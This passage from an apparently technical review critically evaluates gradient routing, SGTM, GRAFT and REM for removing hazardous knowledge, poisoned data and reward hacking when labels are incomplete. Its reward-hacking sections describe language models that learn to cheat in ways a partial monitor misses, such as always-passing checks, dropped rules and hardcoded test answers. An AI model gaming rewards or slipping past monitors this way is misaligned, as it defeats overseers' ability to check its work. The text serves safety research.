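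In the worked model with two facts, the feature similarity $c$ stays close to 1 with random labels but is unknown with partial labels. Labeling twice as many journal articles would increase $c$ only if the region learned something from the extra articles that also applies to protocols.

### A single word

Cloud and colleagues used about the narrowest label possible, the word "California", and a designated region consisting of a single number. They trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens of educational web text.

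The layers of a transformer pass information through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. Wherever the next token was "California", the researchers blocked the gradient through every entry of this list except the first, from layer 6 to layer 18. The gradient flowed normally for all other tokens.

They then looked for other tokens that had come to use the same entry. Each token $i$ has an *unembedding vector* $U_i$, and the network scores the token as a candidate for the next position by taking the dot product of this vector with the final residual stream. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by

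$$\frac{U_{i,0}}{\lVert U_i\rVert},$$

the cosine similarity between a token's vector and the axis of the first entry. (The direction for "California" happened to come out negative, so the most negative values ranked highest.)

The researchers routed only "California". It ranked first, followed by two variants of the same word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". The top 300 also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with Kenya, Saskatchewan and a few unexpected words such as "timeout" and "villain".

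The entry also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers subtracted 30 from it after layer 10, four of five sampled texts mentioned California, including one that described the state's wine industry as the third largest in Florida. None of the five texts sampled without this change did.

Cloud and colleagues count the ranking as evidence that routing one token localizes a broader concept. But "Oregon" and "California" have similar unembedding vectors in any language model, because they fit into many of the same sentences. Suppose routing gives "California" a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the chosen axis, and "Oregon" has a similarity of 0.6 with "California". If the rest of the "Oregon" vector is unrelated to the axis, its similarity with the axis is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. An unrelated token in a space of 1,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. "Oregon"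 would therefore rank near the top even if the rest of the network had learned everything about Oregon separately.

A control model without routing would show how much of the list comes from this ordinary similarity. Researchers could rank its vocabulary by similarity to its own vector for "California" and see whether the same states and cities appear. Testing for absorption would also require deleting what each model uses to represent California, for example by setting the routed entry to zero in the routed model and removing the California direction from the control. Researchers could then compare how much worse each model becomes at predicting "Oregon". If absorption occurred, the routed model's predictions should worsen more, because the rest of its network learned less about Oregon. Cloud and colleagues reported neither comparison. Steering experiments can't replace these comparisons,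 since pushing an ordinary model toward "California" would probably make other states more likely too.

The experiment shows that a developer can decide before training where the direction for a concept will lie, but it is still unclear whether related concepts also depend on that direction.

### Twenty tokens for virology

In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues did delete the region. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of web text, plus roughly half of a collection of virology texts from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The region was 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

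The labels were 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "herpes", "antibodies" and "PCR". Some were much broader, such as "cell", "gene" and "tumor". The rule ignored context, so it counted "cell" even in "cell phone". In the sentence "The virus enters the cell through a receptor", only the predictions of "virus" and "cell" were routed, and the predictions of all other words trained the whole network as usual. Nearly all of the virology text was therefore unlabeled, and it differed systematically from the labeled text.

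After training, the researchers deleted the region and repaired the network with 32 steps on general web text, about 4 million tokens. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two virology texts and recorded the lowest loss:

| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
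| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The gap between 0.182 and 0.032 is evidence that the deletion did not hurt all text equally. If it had, and the repair had just been incomplete, general text should have kept about as much extra loss as virology did.

However, the network retrained on millions of tokens of general text but only two virology texts, repeated many times. When a reader objected to this imbalance, the researchers retrained the ablated model on its original training mixture, 12 times with different data. The loss on general text returned almost to its starting value, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 higher. This is better evidence, but the mixture is still mostly general text, and a rare subject might recover more slowly whatever the cause of the damage. Deleting the same neurons from an unrouted model would show how much of the 0.1 is due to routing,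 but Cloud and colleagues ran that control only on the children's stories.

The figure of 0.171 shows that ablation did more than make the 20 routed tokens improbable. If those tokens made up 5% of the virology text, their own loss would have risen by about 0.39, and nearly nine tenths of the total increase would still have come from other words.

Those other words include closely related ones such as "viral", for which the result might be no more surprising than Oregon's place in the California list. They also include the verbs, quantities and equipment of a laboratory procedure, which matter more for safety. An average over all of them doesn't show which of these words account for the increase.

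The effect is also modest. A rise of 0.171 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 84% of the probability it did before. Without a model trained on filtered data, it's hard to say what share of the virology knowledge that represents. The natural alternative would be a filter that drops every text containing one of the 20 tokens, but because "cell" is one of them, it would discard a lot of harmless text.

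### Biology outside the biology articles

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM, their version of gradient routing that masks parameter gradients, on labels from a real classifier. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classification service scores articles on 64 topics, and they kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

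Giving each article a single topic guarantees systematic gaps in the labels. An article on malaria might go under medicine even if half of it describes a parasite and a mosquito. Chemistry and environment articles also contain biology. Shilov and colleagues added no artificial errors, so the biology in articles labeled with other topics was their unlabeled forget data.

The region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Of the articles not labeled as biology, a random 90% were unlabeled and the other 10% were used as labeled retain data. This split works against SGTM because the malaria article had a one in ten chance of being used as retain data. SGTM switches the region off for retain data, so the article's biology could then go only into the ordinary parameters.

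The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The *weak filter* removed only the articles labeled as biology. The *strict filter* also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others, with more general text in place of the removed articles.

To make the losses comparable, Shilov and colleagues converted them into *compute penalties*. A penalty of 38% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the unfiltered one:

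| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology. Its 99% penalty corresponds to 1% of the baseline's compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter. The conversion uses a curve fitted to four models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest. The SGTM figure lies slightly below that range, so the exact ratio between the two methods is uncertain.

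For general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's compute penalty as 5% where they present the measurement, but as 6% in their introduction and at the end of the same appendix. Rounding might explain this, since a model that loses 5.4% of its compute needs 5.7% more to catch up. The comparison with filtering matters more, because SGTM ended at the equivalent of 95% of the baseline's compute and the weak filter at 110%, a gap considerably larger than 5%.

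Throughout training, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given level of general loss or of loss on the adjacent subjects, so the difference isn't just a result of stopping with a worse model. After output calibration, the whole distribution of losses on biology text shifted upward, with no long tail of extreme values, so the increase didn't come from only a few tokens. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects.

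#### How much of this is absorption?

Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM let the model learn some harmless medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discarded, and that the model learned less biology from those articles than one trained with the weak filter. Absorption would explain part of this result, but it can't easily explain all of it.

If absorption were perfect, all the biology in the malaria article would go into the region, and after ablation the model would do as badly on that biology as if it had never been trained on the article. The strict filter's model was never trained on that article or any other on medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet SGTM ended up worse at biology than that model. SGTM may also have absorbed biology from articles that the strict filter keeps, such as those on food or geography. If it didn't, the difference must come from something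 other than absorption, most likely ordinary parameters that had come to rely on the region and worked less well without it.

The model's performance before ablation supports this doubt. The region is supposed to absorb new learning by predicting unlabeled biology well. But even with the region in place, SGTM's compute penalty on biology was 85%, meaning the whole network predicted biology only as well as a baseline with 15% of the compute.

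Shilov and colleagues also tried a larger region of 256 neurons and let labeled biology change the embeddings and the MLPs' output weights as well. That model was much better at biology before ablation, with a penalty of 30%. After ablation its penalty was 88%, so this version removed less biology than the weak filter. The looser mask also let labeled biology into parameters that stayed in the network, so this result isn't direct evidence against absorption. But the experiment has no example of a region that learned biology well and whose ablation removed most of it.

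SGTM's advantage over filtering also depended on the strictest mask. The older gradient routing method, which had beaten filtering in the Spanish experiment, achieved about the same balance of biology loss against general loss as the weak filter. It finished training roughly where the weak filter had been after 20% of the filter's steps. Two versions of SGTM that left some gradients unmasked had a worse balance than either filter. Spanish and biology differ in many ways, so the kind of label error may not explain the different results, but results from random gaps in the labels clearly can't be assumed to hold for other gaps.

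The test articles pose another difficulty. Shilov and colleagues measured biology loss on articles that the classifier had labeled as biology. The malaria article belongs to the adjacent subjects, where a low loss counts as success. If the ablated model still knew the parasite's life cycle from medical articles, that knowledge would lower its biology loss only to the extent that it helped the model predict articles like the labeled ones, and it would also lower the loss on adjacent subjects. A direct test would require marking the biological passages in medical articles and measuring the loss on those alone.

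### Relearning biology

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on an even mix of biology and other text. They counted the training steps until each model predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered baseline did. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens.

| Starting model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
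| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal response to the data it should forget, was by far the easiest method to undo. Undoing SGTM took seven times as much biology text, equal to about two thirds of all the biology articles in the corpus. An attacker who needs that much text is practically teaching the subject from scratch, so SGTM passes the most important part of this test, since it didn't merely hide the model's knowledge of biology as RMU did.

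The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to mean much. All the reported counts are multiples of 25, so the two results may be only one measurement apart.

SGTM's worse general knowledge could also have slowed its relearning. The rerun that matched the models on general knowledge used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, taken after 8,500 of about 9,700 training steps for the weak filter and after 8,000 for the strict one. SGTM then took about as long as the weak filter to reach the baseline, and it stayed ahead of the strict filter for roughly the first 100 steps of relearning.

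So general degradation doesn't explain SGTM's resistance to relearning, but SGTM's advantage over the weak filter disappears. The weak filter's model learned freely from the biology in medical and chemistry articles. If absorption had kept that biology out of SGTM's ordinary parameters, SGTM should have had more to relearn than the weak filter's model. Instead, its biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's, and then the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

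A relearning test of this size may not be sensitive enough to settle the question. Tens of millions of biology tokens could easily outweigh whatever the models had learned from articles on other subjects, and the researchers matched the models on general knowledge rather than on medicine and chemistry. But the early part of the curves should be the most sensitive to small differences in the knowledge that remains, and the evidence there goes against SGTM.

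### Deliberate blind spots

No experiment on removing knowledge from a language model seems to have deliberately left one kind of forget text unlabeled and then tested that kind separately. The gaps in the Wikipedia labels are systematic, but leakage can't be calculated because nobody knows how much biology those gaps contain.

Roland and colleagues came close to the harder test in 2026, using real texts on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. But they removed labels by splitting each portion of the training data in half, so both halves contained the same kinds of text. Their data would suit the harder test well. The nuclear physics texts, for instance, come partly from a US Department of Energy repository and partly from a preprint server. Researchers could label only the preprints, measure the loss on each source separately, and compare the results with those of a model trained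 with the same number of labels spread across both sources.

The closest thing to such a test is a reinforcement learning experiment in which Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their monitors blind spots. In their arithmetic puzzle, the model returns a solution and the code that checks it. It can cheat by writing a check that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or by substituting easier numbers. The monitor flagged every check that always passes and none of the other cheats.

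When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped writing checks that always pass and instead removed the rule about numbers on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it wrote such checks on up to 38% of attempts during training, and deleting the region left a total cheating rate of only 1.6%. This result is weaker evidence of absorption than it appears. The flagged cheat already earned full reward, so the unflagged ones never became common in training and the region had little to absorb.

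Some of their six smaller environments come closer. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions, such as the color of a banana, and earns a small bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor misses "indeed". Across the six environments, penalizing or filtering the flagged answers produced models that cheated almost exclusively in unflagged ways. In some environments, the routed model also used unflagged cheats throughout training, so the region had unflagged cheating to absorb. After ablation, the routed models cheated less than those from any other method.

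This result is limited evidence about virology, for two reasons. First, the researchers also used the labels outside of routing, by running part of the training with the region switched off and penalizing flagged cheats during that part. Second, "indeed" and "actually" are nearly interchangeable, whereas a protocol is very different from a journal article.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that routing will fail if what the region learns from flagged cheats doesn't apply to unflagged ones. They have some evidence on how far it applies. They took the model trained on the arithmetic puzzle and, without further training, gave it programming problems with visible tests. With the region in place, it cheated on about 40% of them, compared with 11.5% for the model they had started from. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into the program, which isn't possible in the puzzle.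 Deleting the region lowered the rate to 9.9%. But the prompts closely resembled those of the puzzle. In four of five less similar variants, the model with its region intact cheated at a rate within 2 percentage points of the starting model's.

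## Reinforcement learning with few labeled episodes

In reinforcement learning, a network produces its own training data. It attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt (an *episode*), and training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. Missing labels cause an extra problem because a policy that can distinguish labeled episodes from unlabeled ones may learn to behave well only in the labeled ones.

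### A diamond, a ghost and a missing label

Cloud and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated 5-by-5 grid. An agent starts on a random square, and two other random squares hold a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond and avoid the ghost. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one or has taken 32 steps.

At the start of each episode, the program marks each of these two squares as labeled with probability $p$, independently of the other. If the agent reaches a labeled square, the developer learns which of the two it was. If the agent reaches an unlabeled square, the developer learns only that it reached one of the two. The policy sees the whole board, including the marks.

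No reward based on these labels alone can specify the wanted behavior. The developer can't tell an unlabeled diamond from an unlabeled ghost, so both must earn the same reward, $c$. Suppose the ghost is two steps away and the diamond four. Rewards shrink by 3% per step, so the ghost is worth $0.94c$ and the diamond $0.89c$. If $c$ is positive, the agent earns more by going to the ghost. If $c$ is negative and reaching nothing earns 0, it does best by avoiding both.

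### Two experts and a gate

Cloud and colleagues gave the policy two small networks, a diamond expert $E_D$ and a ghost expert $E_G$, and a gate $\Gamma$ that produces a number between 0 and 1. For a board $s$, the network computes

$$h(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_D(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_G(s),$$

and a final layer turns $h$ into probabilities for the four moves. The reward is 1 for reaching either square, so it never discourages the agent from going to the ghost.

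The labels affect only which parts of the network change:

- After an episode that ends at a labeled diamond, the diamond expert learns and the ghost expert doesn't. An extra loss term also trains the gate to favor the diamond expert on such boards.
- After an episode that ends at a labeled ghost, the roles are reversed.
- After any other episode, both experts and the gate learn as usual.

The experts share the final layer, which learns from every episode. After training, the developer fixes $\Gamma$ at 1, which removes the ghost expert and should leave an agent that heads for diamonds.

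The researchers compared this with three alternatives that used a single expert and no gate:

| Method | Episodes used | Reward for an unlabeled square |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | All | 1 |
| Filtering | Those with a known outcome | None, since the episode is discarded |
| Oracle filter | A random fraction $p$ | The true reward, 1 or −1 |

The oracle filter violates the problem's assumptions by using labels that the developer doesn't have. It shows how much an agent could learn from a fair sample of fully labeled episodes.

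### Results at 1%, 5% and 10% labeling

With 1% labeling, gradient routing beat naive training and filtering, though Cloud and colleagues describe its performance only as nontrivial. With 5%, it did about as well as the other two methods with 30%. This comparison somewhat favors the other two methods. The test boards have the same share of labeled squares as the training boards, so a policy that behaves well only near labeled squares scores better at higher labeling rates.

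With naive training, the agent learned exactly the behavior that the reward favors. It avoided labeled ghosts and went to an unlabeled ghost whenever one was closer than the diamond. With filtering and less than 40% labeling, the agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained. Filtering discards every episode that ends at an unlabeled diamond, so boards without a labeled diamond never provide an example of success.

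With 10% labeling, the oracle filter needed three to four times as many training steps as gradient routing to reach the same performance. Gradient routing can learn to navigate from every episode, while the oracle filter uses only a tenth of them. But the oracle filter's return was eventually about 0.2 higher, on a scale where reaching a diamond earns 1 and reaching a ghost earns −1. The routed agent almost never sought out the ghost, but it walked into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because its training had never given it a reason to go around.

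Cloud and colleagues count this experiment as evidence of absorption, but one of their controls makes that doubtful. They fixed the gate at 0.5 so that both experts took part equally in every decision. Routing alone made the experts specialize early in training, but on average the specialization then faded. Absorption should work under these conditions, since the ghost expert is active in every unlabeled episode.

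The gate without routing didn't produce reliable specialization either, so the method needs both the gate and routing. A likely explanation is that the gate learns from labeled episodes to recognize boards where the agent will go to the ghost. Because the gate multiplies each expert's output, it also scales each expert's gradient, so a gate near 0 sends nearly all of an unlabeled episode's update to the ghost expert. This mechanism is closer to classifying the unlabeled episodes than to absorption.

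### Early stopping

A simple change improves naive training. Researchers who later reproduced the experiment noticed that the naive policy's true performance rises and then falls as the policy learns to exploit unlabeled squares. They therefore held out between 20% and 50% of the labeled episodes from training, periodically measured the policy's return on them, and kept the version with the highest return.

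With 1% labeling and eight random seeds, this *early stopping* made naive training perform mostly as well as gradient routing, though gradient routing's peak was still slightly higher. The researchers chose the stopping settings by hand for this test. They also tried random settings at other labeling rates, but compared those results with values read by eye from Cloud and colleagues' published graph.

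Early stopping requires held-out episodes that represent the situations the policy will face, and holding them out leaves fewer for training. Representative episodes are easy to get when labels are missing at random, but much harder to get when some kinds of episode are never labeled.

The held-out return is also a weak check because all the held-out episodes are labeled and the policy's input includes that label, so a policy that avoids only labeled ghosts should do well on them. Early stopping probably works here because the held-out return levels off before the policy has fully learned to exploit unlabeled squares. On another task, the policy might learn to exploit them while the held-out return is still rising.

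### Is this semi-supervised reinforcement learning?

Cloud and colleagues call the gridworld a *scalable oversight* problem, by which they mean learning effectively from limited supervision. The researchers who reproduced it object that the term now usually refers to methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, such as debates between AI systems. They would call the gridworld semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

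They seem to be right. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) defines semi-supervised reinforcement learning using a set of related tasks drawn from one distribution. The agent can practice on all of them, but the reward is available on only some, and the goal is a policy that does well across the whole distribution. In the gridworld, by contrast, the agent's own choices determine whether an episode gets a label, and the policy can see where the labels are. Neither difference makes the gridworld a test of better human judgment.

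The name suggests a comparison that is missing from both studies. A developer could train a *reward model* on labeled episodes, then use it to predict the reward in unlabeled ones. Finn and colleagues found that this often worked better than training a policy only where rewards are available and relying on it to generalize. Their own method, which infers the reward from the agent's successful attempts, did better still.

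A reward model also gets around the argument that no reward function can specify the wanted behavior, because that argument covers only rewards computed from the label alone. A reward model that takes the board as input could learn from labeled episodes that diamonds are good and ghosts are bad. The supervisor isn't supposed to know what is on an unlabeled square, but the experts and the gate take the board as input too, so it seems fair to let a reward model do the same.

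Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested a reward model on a very similar problem. A simulated robot waters plants in a room but can observe its rewards only in the left half. Strictly, the task is unsolvable, because the robot's observations can't rule out that watering is harmful in the right half. But the reward model generalized, and the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. The policy received a signal showing whether the robot was in the monitored half, but the reward model did not. The natural equivalent in the gridworld would be to hide the labeling marks from a reward model.

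This approach fails when the unlabeled cases are of a different kind from the labeled ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half only, with a penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different. In another version of the room, the researchers trained 500 reward models and optimized the policy for the more pessimistic ones. This cut the watering of one unfamiliar plant to about a fifth, without reducing that of ordinary plants. Gradient routing has no obvious advantage here, since an expert that has never trained on a labeled cactus may not respond to one either.

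### Reward hacking in language models

The same problem arises when language models learn to cheat on their tasks and a monitor catches only some of the cheating. Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to this case in October 2026 and called the method GRAFT. They freeze a pretrained model and add two small sets of neurons to every MLP, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the adapters together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, and all other attempts update both. Deleting the forget adapter after training should remove the cheating.

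The choice of adapter matters. With LoRA, the more common kind, two unrestricted adapters would turn a weight matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

for every example. An unflagged cheat would therefore change both adapters identically, regardless of what either had already learned. Real LoRA matrices are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues found that they still localized behavior less well than separate neurons.

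Ward and colleagues also had to change how reinforcement learning scores attempts. In the standard algorithm they started from, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores +0.25 and the honest failure scores −0.75. Only these two attempts change the retain adapter, and on balance they would discourage honest attempts. Ward and colleagues therefore leave flagged attempts out of the average, which changes the two scores to +0.5 and −0.5.

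They also trained the model some of the time with the forget adapter switched off, so that the model would still work after the adapter was deleted. For the arithmetic puzzle, they did this on ordinary programming problems where cheating was impossible. This step made no clear difference for the puzzle, but without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of their six smaller environments.

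On the puzzle, routing removed the cheating and kept the benefits of training. After deletion, the model's honest solve rate was 16 to 19 percentage points higher than the starting model's, depending on which reported figures are used. Penalizing flagged cheats could easily have misled a developer. Among the models trained without GRAFT, the one that looked best by the measures a developer would have had cheated on 28% of attempts.

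*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterward. It did as well as GRAFT when cheating was possible on only half of the puzzles.

#### Labeling only a tenth of the detectable cheats

In the six smaller environments, Ward and colleagues kept the monitor's blind spots and also made it miss some of the cheats it could detect, flagging each with a probability of only 50%, 25% or 10%. At every level, GRAFT led to less cheating than a reward penalty based on the same flags. Even at 10%, it often reduced cheating substantially, though it also often did worse on the intended task. These results are averages over three runs, and part of GRAFT's own training again penalized flagged cheats.

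Results can depend heavily on which cheats the monitor misses. In an environment with addition problems, the model earned a bonus for using the same four words as in the banana example, but the monitor flagged only answers containing "indeed". When Ward and colleagues reversed this, so that the monitor missed "indeed" and caught the other three, the model still cheated about 60% of the time after deletion. A similar reversal did little harm in two other environments, where a substantial share of the cheats remained detectable.

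Routing can also fail because it leaves the reward for cheating in place. In one version of a sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list unsorted, and it learned to do so on every prompt. It then produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce, so the retain adapter couldn't learn to sort. A reward penalty did slightly better there, because it makes honest attempts relatively more rewarding.

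#### Recorded attempts and a larger model

In their largest experiment, Ward and colleagues used fine-tuning on recorded attempts at coding tasks instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and a random 20% of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the routed 32-billion-parameter model did so on none of the 99 test tasks. GRAFT also did better than training the forget adapter on labeled cheats and then freezing it, so the adapter's continued learning from unlabeled recordings may have helped. But the researchers trained only one model per method.

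The routed model never cheated, which is odd. With the same prompt, the untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks, and so did a model trained only on honest recordings. If routing had only kept the retain adapter from learning to cheat, the routed model should have cheated about as often as these two.

The retain adapter must therefore have learned something that works against cheating. The forget adapter may have made cheating too likely on unlabeled honest recordings, and the retain adapter may have learned to compensate. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave this correction with nothing to cancel it. This helps if the aim is to stop a behavior, but it means that a low rate of cheating after deletion doesn't by itself show that the unlabeled cheats mainly trained the forget adapter.

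## Partial labels used after training

Developers often discover a problem in their training data only after the model is finished. Retraining a large model is expensive, so it would be useful to add a region to the trained network and still move into that region what the network had learned from the unlabeled examples. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers with corrupted training data.

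### Finding only some of the corrupted examples

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a developer learns after training that someone tampered with the data, but can identify only some of the tampered examples. *Corrective unlearning* means using those examples to remove the effect of all the tampered ones. In unlearning for privacy, by contrast, a deletion request specifies exactly which data to remove, so the ideal result is a model retrained without those data. In corrective unlearning, retraining without the identified examples is the same as filtering data with incomplete labels, and the model learns the corruption again from the examples the developer missed.

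Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption. In *poisoning*, they added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and relabeled those images as class zero, so the network learned to classify images with the patch as class zero. In *interclass confusion*, they swapped the labels of half of the cat and dog images.

Retraining without the found images did nothing against the patch until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. The 100 left at 80%, or 0.2% of the training set, were still enough to cause trouble. With cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as the share of found images rose. The patch is a single simple rule that a model can learn from a few examples, whereas correctly labeled cats increasingly outnumber mislabeled ones as the found images are removed.

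An existing method, *selective synaptic dampening* (SSD), removed the patch's effect with only 10% of the poisoned images. SSD estimates how much each parameter matters for the found images compared with the other training data, then shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. In the poisoning test, it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points, and it didn't help at all with the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues suggest that the patch depends on a few specialized parameters, while the confusion is spread across many. The largest importance ratios were around 800 for the patch and below 200 for the confusion.

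Ordinary training can sometimes concentrate a pattern in a few parameters without any routing. When it does, a small share of the corrupted examples is enough to locate those parameters, and deleting the parameters also removes what the model learned from the corrupted examples that had not been identified.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) made SSD less damaging. It changed the importance estimate to produce fewer extreme values, and it gradually strengthened the dampening until the network gave the poisoned label to only a fifth as many of the found images as before. This stopping rule uses the found images as a stand-in for the hidden ones. On average, Potion corrected 94% of the poison, compared with 83% for SSD and 41% for retraining, and it lowered general accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for SSD. With a single found image, it still corrected 68%.

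### Moving the corruption into new neurons

Potion searches for the place where a network has already stored the corruption. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, instead try to move it to a place they have chosen. REM has four steps:

1. *Expand.* Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. *Remove.* Train the original neurons to stop giving the wrong labels on the found images, until accuracy on those labels drops below 20%. This step uses negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. It uses no other training data, because the hidden corrupted images would teach the corruption again.
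3. *Repair and redirect.* Train the expanded network on all the data, including the found images with their wrong labels. This restores the general accuracy lost in step 2. Meanwhile, keep applying NPO to the original neurons, so that the new neurons have to account for the wrong labels.
4. *Drop.* Delete the new neurons.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate for up to a quarter as many passes through the data as the original training took.

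In step 3, each image uses all the original neurons but only a fixed 20% of the new ones. The corrupted images that were found all share the same 20%, which becomes a channel for the corruption. Every other image, whether clean or corrupted, gets its own random 20%, so it uses about a fifth of the channel's neurons on average. The channel can help predict the wrong label of a corrupted image that wasn't found only through this overlap. Schoepf and colleagues also tested an ideal version that sent every corrupted image through the shared channel, and REM came close to matching it.

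### Results by share found and by regularity

Schoepf and colleagues varied the share of corrupted images that were found, from 10% to 100%, and the corruption's *regularity*, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, labels swapped between two classes have medium regularity, and a patch that always leads to class zero has high regularity.

Hidden examples do more harm when the corruption is more regular. A hidden image with a random wrong label mostly affects the prediction for that image, but from a few hidden images with the patch, the network can learn a rule that applies to every image with the patch. Retraining therefore failed more suddenly as regularity increased. Potion, by contrast, handled the patch well but ruined the network when the corruption was less regular, because there was no small set of parameters to dampen.

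REM had no such sudden failure. These averages cover all three kinds of corruption and all ten shares found, with 1,000 corrupted images:

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35% | 90% |
| Potion | 49% | 53% |
| Retraining without the found images | 54% | 90% |
| NPO alone | 65% | 88% |
| REM | 81% | 91% |

REM's lead was smaller in a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, where it corrected 85% of the corrupted images and plain gradient ascent corrected 80%. A version of the original image classifier with twice the capacity had memorized more of the corruption before REM was applied, and REM corrected only 65% of the corrupted images, though it still beat the other methods.

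With half the images found, REM corrected about 77% of the random wrong labels. For the patch, Schoepf and colleagues found that the original neurons gave the poisoned label on 99% of poisoned images before unlearning and on about 10% after five passes, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The network with its new neurons still reproduced the poisoned labels. Half of the poisoned images had not been found, so the original neurons' rate could not have fallen to 10% if the patch had still worked on those images.

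It's less clear that redirection accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, fine-tuning on the remaining images while still applying NPO corrected 77% on average. Redirection without continued NPO corrected 79%, and the two together corrected 81%. Judging by these averages, much of REM's advantage over NPO alone seems to come from combining removal with repair, although Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential. Redirection may matter more for the patch than the averages show.

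Shilov and colleagues say that REM shares gradient routing's absorption property. The patch result supports this, though REM also actively pushes the corruption out of the original neurons. Schoepf and colleagues didn't report a relearning test, so the original neurons may still contain some of the corruption in a form that doesn't affect the answers they produce.

### Recovering facts left out of fine-tuning

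That possibility is serious because common unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this by unlearning a set of facts, fine-tuning the model on some of them, and checking whether the others came back. Training on some examples undoes the removal of others, which is the reverse of absorption.

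The test requires facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Otherwise, fine-tuning might simply teach the answers again. Deeb and Roger divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 questions. They made Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four, and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. They applied the same fine-tuning to the original model and defined

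$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the fifth group}},$$

with both accuracies measured after fine-tuning.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, at settings that lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain data, training on incorrect answers, and RMU. In one series with RMU, recovery still occurred even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

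The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four choices, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so about 80% of the original knowledge would have returned. That is still far too much for a method that is supposed to remove information.

A control with invented birthdays confirmed that training on four groups didn't teach the facts in the fifth. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31% on the fifth group after this training. When a model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, the recovery rate after unlearning was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Recently fine-tuned knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so tests that insert facts and then remove them can make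 unlearning look too robust.

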